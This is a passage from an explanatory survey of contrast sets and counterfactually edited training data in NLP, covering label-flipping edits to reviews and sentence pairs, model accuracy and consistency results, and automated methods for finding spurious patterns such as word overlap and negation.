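| The acting is superb. | positive / positive | The acting is dreadful. | negative / negative | yes |
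| Everyone should see it. | positive / positive | Everyone should skip it. | negative / positive | no |
| There is not a dull minute. | positive / negative | There is not a lively minute. | negative / negative | no |

The classifier is right on two of the three originals and two of the three edits, so its accuracy is 67% on both. Its consistency is 33%, because it labels both the original and the edit correctly in only one pair. A classifier that always gave the same label would have a consistency of zero on such pairs, even if half of its predictions were right.

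### Results on film reviews

For IMDB, three experts edited 488 test reviews and another 100 for development. Writing and checking the edits took them about 70 hours, or roughly seven minutes per review. Gardner and colleagues then tested a BERT classifier trained only on unedited reviews and compared it with researchers from the project who had not written the edits. These researchers judged a sample of at least 100 pairs.

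| | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% |
| People | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT was about as accurate as the people on the original reviews. On the edited reviews, its accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower, while the people did as well as before. Harder reviews or bad labels alone therefore don't explain BERT's drop.

BERT's consistency was 77.8%, so it made at least one mistake in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the originals (6.2%) and the edits (15.8%) add up to almost the same figure, which means it hardly ever got both versions wrong. Since the two versions have opposite gold labels, BERT must have given both the same label whenever it got exactly one right. So in about 22% of the pairs, an edit that reversed the reviewer's opinion did not change BERT's prediction.

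### The other nine datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The scores are percentages, but the metric differs between datasets. Some metrics give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
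| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting, arithmetic and order of events in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence about two photographs is true | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
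| UD English | Which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things usually happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The score fell on every dataset, most of all on DROP, whose crowd workers had left several patterns in the questions. "Two" was the most common answer to questions that begin with "How many", and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage. The experts added reasoning steps to some questions, reversed the meaning of others (such as by changing "shortest" to "longest"), and changed the order or dates of events. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 67.5 on the added steps, 53.2 on the reversals and 47.3 on the changed events. The last score is consistent with a model that takes the order of events from the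 order of the text, but it comes from only 25 examples.

The parsing result is easier to interpret. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The expert edited 150 sentences this way, changing only the words after the preposition. The published scores imply that the parser got exactly one version right in about 76% of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that its choice depends mostly on whether "demanded" or "talks" has the stronger affinity to "with", and little on the words that follow. This weakness doesn't show on a standard test, where a parser of the same design scores 95.7%.

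Some of the other declines are harder to attribute to the models. On Quoref, human scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, nearly half as much as the model's. On ROPES, they fell by 3 points. Gardner and colleagues report human scores for only four of the ten datasets, and DROP isn't one of them. Some of the DROP edits added a reasoning step, so the lower scores there may partly reflect harder questions.

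Consistency is also hard to compare between datasets, because a model has to get every example in a set right and the sets differ in size. IMDB has one edit per review, while BoolQ has almost five per original question. If errors on BoolQ were independent, a model with these accuracies would be consistent on about 17% of the sets. The actual figure is 59%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of the sets.

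### Why a high score proves little

Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong prediction on a sound example shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place there, but correct predictions can't show that the boundary is right, because the experts write only a few of the many possible edits. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat a model's score as an upper bound on how well the model matches the task near the test examples.

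Expert edits could easily fail to reveal that a classifier relies on in-text ratings. Suppose a positive review ends in "8/10" and an expert rewrites it as a negative one. Because the review has to stay coherent, the expert would probably lower the score too, perhaps to 3/10. A classifier that used only the score would then label both versions correctly and count as consistent. If the expert left the score alone, the gold label would be open to dispute.

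The problem would barely affect the overall figure, because only around 20 of the 488 reviews are likely to contain a rating.

A low score doesn't identify the artifact either. When MiCE changes a prediction, the cause must be among the words it changed. When a prediction stays the same after an expert's edit, the classifier may have relied too much on the unchanged words, which are most of the review, or processed the new ones incorrectly. In one edited review, the "greatest" film of 2002 became the "most horrendous" and "beautiful" became "less than beautiful", but a remark about real freedom of speech stayed. If a classifier still classified this review as positive, the reason could be the leftover praise, the word "beautiful", or something about the film's subject.

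Sorting the edits by type helps a little in finding what a model relies on. On MATRES, the model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order in which the text mentions two events, and on 60.0% of those that changed a conjunction, such as "once" to "before". This difference is modest, and even a large one would show only which kind of edit is harder for the model. The parser's habit was visible because every edit kept the verb, the noun and the preposition the same.

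### Contrast sets written by programs

In the 2017 contest, two of the four breaker teams generated their edits mainly by program, and they came last. Gardner and colleagues also doubted that automation would work for label-changing edits, because a program usually has to be able to do the task before it can reliably change the correct answer. Several groups have tried to avoid this problem by using explicit rules.

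*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a hand-built grammar of English. The program converts a sentence into a formal description of its meaning, changes one feature such as the tense, and generates a new sentence from the result. For example, the premise "Alice is driving a car" contradicts the hypothesis "Alice is playing piano". If the premise is changed to say that Alice *will be* driving and the hypothesis to say that she *was* playing, the label becomes neutral. RoBERTa-large labelled 93.2% of the original pairs correctly, but only 5.4% of the pairs with this change of tense.

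The rules sometimes assign the wrong label, since "Alice died" does contradict "Alice will be eating". But three experts agreed with 76% of the labels for label-changing edits, so wrong labels don't explain most of the 88-point drop. A likelier reason is that the training data lacked such mismatched tenses, as Li and colleagues found none in the data they could analyse. The result shows a gap in what the model learned, but it doesn't show that the model used an artifact to pass the original test. The program also transformed only about a fifth of the sentence pairs.

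*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) applied rules to reasoning steps instead of grammar. Its program breaks a question into steps, removes or changes one, then writes a new question and works out the answer. The program produced 61,231 examples from DROP, and crowd workers judged 85% of those they checked to be valid. TASE, a strong model on DROP, fell from 83.5 to 54.8 on the new examples. Invalid examples account for part of this drop. With the mix of edits held constant, TASE scored 65.9 on examples the workers had judged valid and 57.3 on unchecked ones.

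The largest drop, almost 50 points, came from removing a reasoning step, which ought to make a question easier. This rules out the objection that the edited questions were harder. However, training TASE on the program's examples hardly changed its score on the experts' edits (60.4 before and 61.1 after), so the two seem to test rather different skills.

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) used structured lists of the objects in each image to edit questions about it. With six question templates, it produced up to 32,802 edited questions from a pool of 132,062.

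A language model can make these edits without such rules. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite SNLI hypotheses with as few changes as possible so that the label changed. It wrote 3,000 in 90 minutes. The classifier ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the original test set and 83.2% on the rewritten examples. But Lin checked only a tenth of the examples by hand and reported no error rate. If about 7% of the labels were wrong, that alone could explain the drop.

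### Language models of 2025 and 2026

More recent studies apply the same idea to large language models, using new questions instead of the 2020 sets. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) takes 279 of the hardest problems in a mathematics dataset and edits each in two ways. The simple edit serves as a control, and the hard edit is meant to make the original method fail. Every model did worse on the hard edits, and many errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking whether it still fitted.

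*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) keeps each question the same and changes the database that the model has to consult. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini answered 77.03% correctly with the original data and 58.11% with the altered data. The researchers read the models' explanations and found that many relied on real-world facts that the altered table contradicted. The models were using general knowledge as a shortcut, which works on the original tables because they agree with it. The explanations helped to identify this shortcut, which the drop in accuracy alone would not have revealed.

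Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and reworded each in four ways. Like Gardner and colleagues, they count a model as consistent only if it gets every version right. They ran the tests in April 2026:

| Model | Original questions | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
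| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all five versions right only 59% of the time, so the 60.3% is less bad than it looks. Most of the rewordings preserve the answer. The one that reverses it, for example by asking whether the ground is *not* wet, caused little trouble, and even GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reversed question right in 94.6% of cases. That model did worst (72.4%) when the question replaced "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". This version requires an extra step of logic, so a mistake on it need not come from an artifact.

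Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering left its consistency unchanged at 86.6%. The model improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions with words such as "all" and "some", where it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times. Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as wrong and attribute them to excessive caution. However, "all" does not imply "some" in modern formal logic, because "all A are B" is true even when no A exists. If the questions depend on that inference, some of these failures may be disagreements about the gold label.

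## Reviews rewritten by crowd workers as training data

Label-changing edits can be used for training as well as testing. Counterfactually augmented data is training data to which people or programs have added edited copies with the opposite label. Each pair of nearly identical texts is meant to make a model rely on the words that differ, since the rest of the text fits both labels. Kaushik and colleagues tried this in 2019 on IMDB reviews and SNLI sentence pairs.

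### The editing task

To keep the work manageable, the researchers dropped the longest fifth of the IMDB reviews and drew 2,500 of the remaining training reviews, half positive and half negative. Each review went to two crowd workers, who had to revise it so that the opposite label applied and the text stayed coherent, without making unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

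The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, neither revision passed. They kept one revision at random for each of the other 2,440 reviews and divided the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Two workers who revised the same review mostly changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues recorded each position where a worker had replaced or inserted text, then divided the number of positions recorded for both workers by the number recorded for at least one. This overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for the longest.

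The 25.5% agreement between workers helps to interpret MiCE's overlap of only 29.8% with the experts' edits. If two workers changed the same number of words, that agreement would mean that each changed about 41% of the words the other changed. People's edits don't match each other much more than MiCE's matched theirs, so most of MiCE's mismatch probably reflects the many ways to reverse a review.

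### Eight ways to reverse a review

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | Atlantis "is fantastic" becomes "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "realistic" goes into quotation marks, followed by "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting modifiers | a landscape becomes a "predictable" landscape |
| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating" becomes "highly expected" |
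| Inserting phrases | "hardly any action" gains "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
| Weakening with qualifiers | "more and more intriguing" becomes "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Shifting the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" becomes "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing ratings | "3 stars out of 10" becomes "8 stars out of 10" |

In the last example, the reviewer had called a scene one of the "worst" in a sports movie. The worker changed this to one of the "wildest" and raised the score by five stars. The worker had been told to change only what was necessary, so the new score suggests that people see a score as part of the opinion. The requirement to keep the review coherent may explain the edit just as well. Either way, the worker had a reason to change the score that did not apply to the film's genre.

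Kaushik and colleagues don't say how many workers changed a rating. If ratings are as common in this sample as in the counts by Friedman and colleagues, only about 60 of the 1,707 training reviews contain one.

### Results on film reviews

They trained five kinds of classifier. One was a Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The table gives its accuracy and BERT's, in percent:

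| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

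(The paper's introduction gives 81.7% where its table has 81.5%.)

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones, and the one trained on revised reviews also did badly on the originals, so the revised reviews have patterns of their own. A BERT classifier trained to distinguish original from revised reviews was right 77.3% of the time. High accuracy on revised reviews may therefore come partly from learning how these workers edit.

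Tests on other kinds of text avoid this problem. Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on a mix of original and edited reviews with classifiers trained on 3,400 original ones. The mix raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across the five classifiers, it helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. On original IMDB reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The two training sets had the same number of reviews but did not cost the same, since ordinary IMDB reviews come with free labels.

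A linear classifier gives every word a weight. When Kaushik and colleagues trained one on original reviews, "romantic" was among the strongest signs of a positive review and "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative one. "Minutes" also counted as negative, which fits the link between mentions of a film's length and bad reviews. A worker who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as positive leaves "horror" in place, so the word occurs once with each label. In classifiers trained on both the original and rewritten reviews, these words lost their predictive weight.

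Kaushik and colleagues write that the workers never edited such words. That is too strong, at least for "even". It is on the paper's list of negative signs and among the words the workers most often removed and inserted.

The researchers also deleted the words that the workers had changed from the original training reviews. The remaining text should fit either label, yet a Bi-LSTM trained on it still labelled 60.2% of the intact test reviews correctly. BERT got 49.2%, no better than guessing, so it learned nothing useful from that text.

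### Results on sentence pairs

For SNLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels, so every original pair gained four edited versions. Three other workers checked each label, and about 9% of the data failed the checks. The scores below are for BERT:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
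| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

After training on half a million ordinary pairs, BERT still got only 54.3% of the pairs with a revised premise right. Training on the edits raised that score more than training on fifty times as many ordinary examples as in the third row, but it lowered accuracy on original pairs by over four points.

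Kaushik and colleagues found that a Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with a revised premise, far below chance. Each premise was revised once for each of the other two labels, while the hypothesis stayed the same, so the model makes the same prediction for the original and both revisions. If that prediction is correct for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. Otherwise, it is correct for one of them. The expected accuracy on revised pairs is therefore (100 − 69.0)/2, or 15.5%, almost exactly the measured result.

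The same network reached 44.0% accuracy on original pairs when trained on the hypotheses from the combined data, compared with 60.2% when trained on those from the same number of ordinary pairs. The cues were much weaker in the combined data but still present.

### When edits remove an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits remove a link between a word and a label. Take the word "romantic", and suppose that biased collectors have discarded negative reviews containing it with probability *r* = 1/2, so that two thirds of the remaining reviews with the word are positive. Editors now revise randomly chosen reviews, and someone labels the results. Among the edited reviews that contain "romantic", let *s* be the share whose label has changed, and *e* the share that did not contain the word before the edit. The share with a positive label is then

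[1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*).

This equals one half only if

*r*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*) = 0.

The skew therefore disappears if there was no bias to begin with (*r* = 0), if editors newly inserted every "romantic" in the edited reviews (*e* = 1), or if the label changes exactly half of the time (*s* = 1/2). Gardner and colleagues consider only the last of these practical. It is easiest to understand when editors leave the word alone, so that *e* = 0:

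| Share of labels that change | Positive share among edited reviews with "romantic" |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Half | 1/2 |
| All | 1/3 |

If every label is reversed, a word that the edits leave in place, such as "romantic", is as strongly associated with a label as before, but with the opposite one. Kaushik's workers always reversed the label, which explains why linear classifiers trained only on the revised reviews also relied on irrelevant words. Keeping the originals in the training data solves this problem because each review containing "romantic" is then paired with one that has the opposite label. Exactly half of the reviews containing the word are therefore positive, however biased the collectors were.

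Gardner and colleagues checked the theory on two contrast sets. For the median word in the edited BoolQ questions, the label had changed in 43% of cases, and hardly any word still had a detectable link to an answer. The experts who edited the IMDB reviews reversed every label, and the edited reviews looked no less skewed than the originals.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that words are independent of each other and that whether an editor adds a word is unrelated to whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that no human editor works like this, and offer the result as a guideline for monitoring a project.

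### What the edits do to ratings

Ratings violate the last assumption completely, because workers add a low score only when they are making a review negative. If every worker who reverses a review also reverses its score, any low score in an edited review is new, so *e* = 1 and the formula gives a balanced result, but the real result is far from balanced.

The 915 training reviews in which Friedman and colleagues found a rating or a similar phrase show how different. If workers edited all of these and always reversed the score, the combined data would contain just as many reviews with a low rating, and 97.9% of them would be negative. The outcome depends on how many workers change the score:

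| Workers who reverse the score | Ratings that agree with the label, originals and edits combined |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 74% |
| All | 98% |

So the procedure can break the link between "horror" and the negative label without breaking the link between "3 stars" and that label. It might even make a classifier rely more on ratings, because some of the other cues have become less predictive. Repeating the test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who changed only the scores, on a classifier trained on the combined data would show whether either happens.

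Whether this is a failure depends on whether a score should count as part of the sentiment. The workers decided this themselves, although nobody had asked them to. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* raises the general problem that if annotators decide by intuition what may change, it is hard to know what kind of robustness the edited data can guarantee.

A developer who wants a classifier to ignore scores needs a different edit, one that reverses the score but keeps the prose and the label. MiCE produced such a text when it changed 7/10 to 4/10 in a positive review. Training on this review would weaken the classifier's reliance on scores if the review kept its positive label. Ross and colleagues warn against training on such edits, and their warning applies if the new label comes from the classifier's flipped prediction. They therefore advise researchers to consider carefully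 "how to select and label edited instances".

### Weak gains on new data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the NLI edits helps on a different dataset, MultiNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals that the workers had revised. The model trained on the original and revised pairs did better on MultiNLI than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

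A likely reason is that edited copies repeat most of their source. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues point out that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer the further explanation that twin texts teach a model to disregard whatever the worker left unchanged, including words that matter. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can predict the new label from the verb alone. Changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false, but the number is the same under both labels in this pair, so the model can learn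 to ignore it.

They proved a version of this for a simple linear model with genuine and spurious features. A model trained with the edited examples added has a larger error than one trained without them if editors change only some of the genuine features and those features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by its squared strength.

Their experiments with RoBERTa fit the theory. They sorted the NLI edits by type and trained on 700 pairs of original and edited examples of a single type. The comparison model learned from 1,400 ordinary examples:

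| Test edits | Trained on insertions | Trained on ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 74.9% |
| Replaced words | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Changed quantities | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| Added or removed negations | 55.0% | 69.3% |

Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they mixed in more types of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed. With all types included, the edits helped only below about 2,000 examples, and beyond that ordinary data was better. The effect also depended on the starting model. With small training sets of equal size, edits made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% compared with 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

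Some edits strengthened an existing artifact. Workers often created a contradiction by adding a negation, which made negation an even better predictor of contradiction. On MultiNLI examples where a negation does *not* signal a contradiction, models trained on the edited data reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. As with the ratings, editing weakens the link between a label and the words that editors leave alone, and preserves or strengthens the link between a label and the words they use to change it.

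Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, defend the method by testing whether workers find the words that matter. They replaced random words either inside or outside the edited passages. According to Joshi and He's summary, replacements inside the edited passages hurt performance more. This supports the workers' choices, but it doesn't answer the objection that each worker finds only some of the relevant words.

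### The case for larger edits

If small edits add too little variety, larger ones might do better. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a version of GPT-2 that had learned only from positive or only from negative film reviews. Their program makes it write a new sentence containing the main nouns of the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices", so the topic stays roughly the same while the opinion should change. They trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them edited:

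| Source of edits | Average edit distance | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Program that swaps in antonyms | 13 | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, closer version | 48 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Crowd workers | 20 | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The larger edits did better than the antonyms but no better overall than the crowd workers' small edits. Training on the workers' edits added 2.4 points on Twitter, 1.5 on Amazon and nothing on Yelp, compared with 3.6 to 5.1 points for BERT in the original study. The setups differ, but the smaller gains fit Joshi and He's finding that a better pretrained model benefits less from such edits.

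The size of an edit alone doesn't seem to make it useful. When Howard and colleagues compared looser and closer rewrites of the same sentences, the closer ones were slightly better on Twitter and Amazon. They conclude that the best edits lie somewhere between a minimal change and a free rewrite. Only about half of the 50 closer edits they checked had changed the sentiment, though all of them had the opposite label in the training data. Surprisingly, such data still helped, perhaps partly because the sentences were more varied.

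To make edits more varied, *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) searches about eight million sentences from other reviews for ones with the opposite sentiment, and prompts GPT-3 to use some of their words in the edit. Adding 1,700 of these edits to the IMDB training data raised a classifier's accuracy on tweets from 75.3% to 78.1%, while the same number of crowd edits raised it to 75.8%. On the experts' contrast set, the crowd edits led to higher accuracy, 86.7% compared with 84.6% for the *CORE* edits.

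Dixit and colleagues applied the statistical test from *Competency Problems* to *CORE*'s edits and the crowd workers' edits, and found more words tied to a label in the crowd workers' reviews. They see this as evidence that *CORE*'s edits are less biased. But when they checked a sample of film reviews by hand, 41% of *CORE*'s labels were wrong. Wrong labels weaken every link between a word and a label, including the proper link between "wonderful" and praise, so the test makes *CORE*'s edits look less biased than they are.

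### Training data edited by language models

Language models can make edits cheaply, but the evidence on the quality of those edits is mixed. *DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3 to edit SNLI examples and reports better results on most tests of robustness. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) compared human and automatic edits as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech, and found that the human edits worked better. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, the 2026 study of edits in several languages, adding edits in all the languages worked better than adding only English ones, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

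Someone still has to decide what the language model may change. *SALAD* (2025) selects the parts of speech that most affect a model's accuracy and puts words from them into the prompt. Under such a rule, the prompt would direct the language model to a film's rating only if numerals were selected, and they might not be, since so few reviews contain a score.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, aimed the edits at known artifacts instead. He searched the SNLI hypotheses for two-word phrases that go with one label. "Nobody is", for example, occurs 1,784 times with contradiction and almost never with another label. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premise to change the label and left the hypothesis as it was. Two language models checked each result, and he kept only the examples that both accepted. In the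 new examples and their originals combined, "nobody is" goes with contradiction exactly half of the time, as the theory of local edits predicts for a phrase that the edits leave unchanged.

He fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, which had already learned from SNLI, on 14,631 originals and their edited twins:

| Training | Original SNLI accuracy | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
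| Further training on the pairs | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training on the pairs and ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Training on the pairs alone made the model worse at ordinary examples. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, randomly reselected for each pass through the data, avoided most of that loss without reducing the gain in consistency.

The consistency scores come from 468 test pairs that the same pipeline built around the same kinds of phrases. They show that the model no longer relies only on those phrases, because a model that saw only the hypothesis would score zero. But some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5-mini edits a premise. In one published example, it created a contradiction by adding that a girl poses for a picture "alone", a word Kaushik's crowd workers had often added for the same purpose. If many edits do this, "alone" in a premise becomes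 a new sign of contradiction. Román Jaimes reports no results on another NLI dataset, where relying on such cues would no longer help.

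## Automatic checks of word overlap, negation and identity terms

Román Jaimes chose his targets by counting two-word phrases in the hypotheses. Such counts can't detect artifacts in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, such as the one that leads NLI models to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could get these right by learning a second shortcut based on negation while keeping the overlap rule.

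They then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The overlap rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are the same. BERT got none of these swapped pairs right. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, but they were about as accurate where the rule fails (77%) as where it works (75%), so they were probably not using the rule.

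When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But when the training data left out passive sentences labeled "entailment", BERT got 0% on them. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the other passive sentences, that a passive premise never entails anything.

### Patterns written as code

McCoy and colleagues suspected the overlap rule before they built their test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tried to find such rules without knowing them in advance. Their program gives GPT-4o batches of 40 training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that recur in the batch but are not required by the task. GPT-4o describes each pattern and writes it as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example.

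For one of the patterns, negation in the hypothesis, the code returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "no", "not", "never" and "didn't". Qwen3-32B, a language model from another company, checks that the code fits the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't. From 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, GPT-4o produced 625 suggestions, of which 172 remained after the program dropped duplicates and faulty code.

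The program then runs each pattern on all 5,000 pairs and counts how often it occurs with each label. The published percentages for negation correspond to these counts for every 3,000 pairs:

| Gold label | Negation in the hypothesis | No negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 316 | 684 |
| Entailment or neutral | 278 | 1,722 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a negation in the two rows:

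(316/684) / (278/1,722) = 2.86.

A ratio of 1 would mean that negation is unrelated to the label. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if the ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant after correction for the large number of patterns. The pattern must pass on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%. The program also drops patterns that occur in more than 90% of the examples with the label, because they may be part of the label's definition. It ranks the rest by a mix of strength and frequency and keeps the top ten.

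### Removing a pattern but keeping the label

These statistics describe the data, so Ravuru and Srivastava next examine the classifier. They take examples that contain a pattern but whose gold label isn't the one associated with it, and check whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often. Both BERT and RoBERTa did this for all ten patterns. This doesn't show that the patterns cause the predictions, because something that tends to accompany them could be responsible.

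To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, GPT-4o edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. For example, it rewrites a contradiction that contains a negation so that the negation is gone but the two sentences still contradict each other. The program then runs the pattern's code to check that the negation is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

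For each accepted edit, the program records the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label *y*:

Δp = p(*y* | edited pair) − p(*y* | original pair).

A classifier that relied only on meaning should barely change its answer after these edits. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. Negation easily met both criteria. The shift averaged −7.9 points over three training runs of BERT, and in one of those runs the 421 edited pairs gave a p-value of about 0.00000002.

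The shift depends on the quality of the edits. In one published example, the hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed it to state that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because the 21 words it checks for include "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that relies on negation in general might respond to "cannot" as it does to the listed words, and the shift would then understate that reliance.

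Other edits make the average shift too large. A human reviewer examined 50 accepted NLI edits and found that five had softened the original, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If one edit in ten weakens a contradiction, and a perfect classifier lowers its probability by 50 points on those, the average shift is −5 points, which exceeds the 3-point threshold even though the classifier uses no shortcut. A control with edits of similar size that leave the pattern in place would help separate the effect of changing the meaning from the effect of removing the pattern, but Ravuru and Srivastava report none.

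### Ten patterns in sentence pairs

BERT met the criteria for nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa for six:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift on BERT, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Shared words make up over half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all different words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
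| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
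| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

The program thus found the overlap rule and the link between negation and contradiction, both of which people had discovered years earlier. One complete run cost less than $10 in language model fees.

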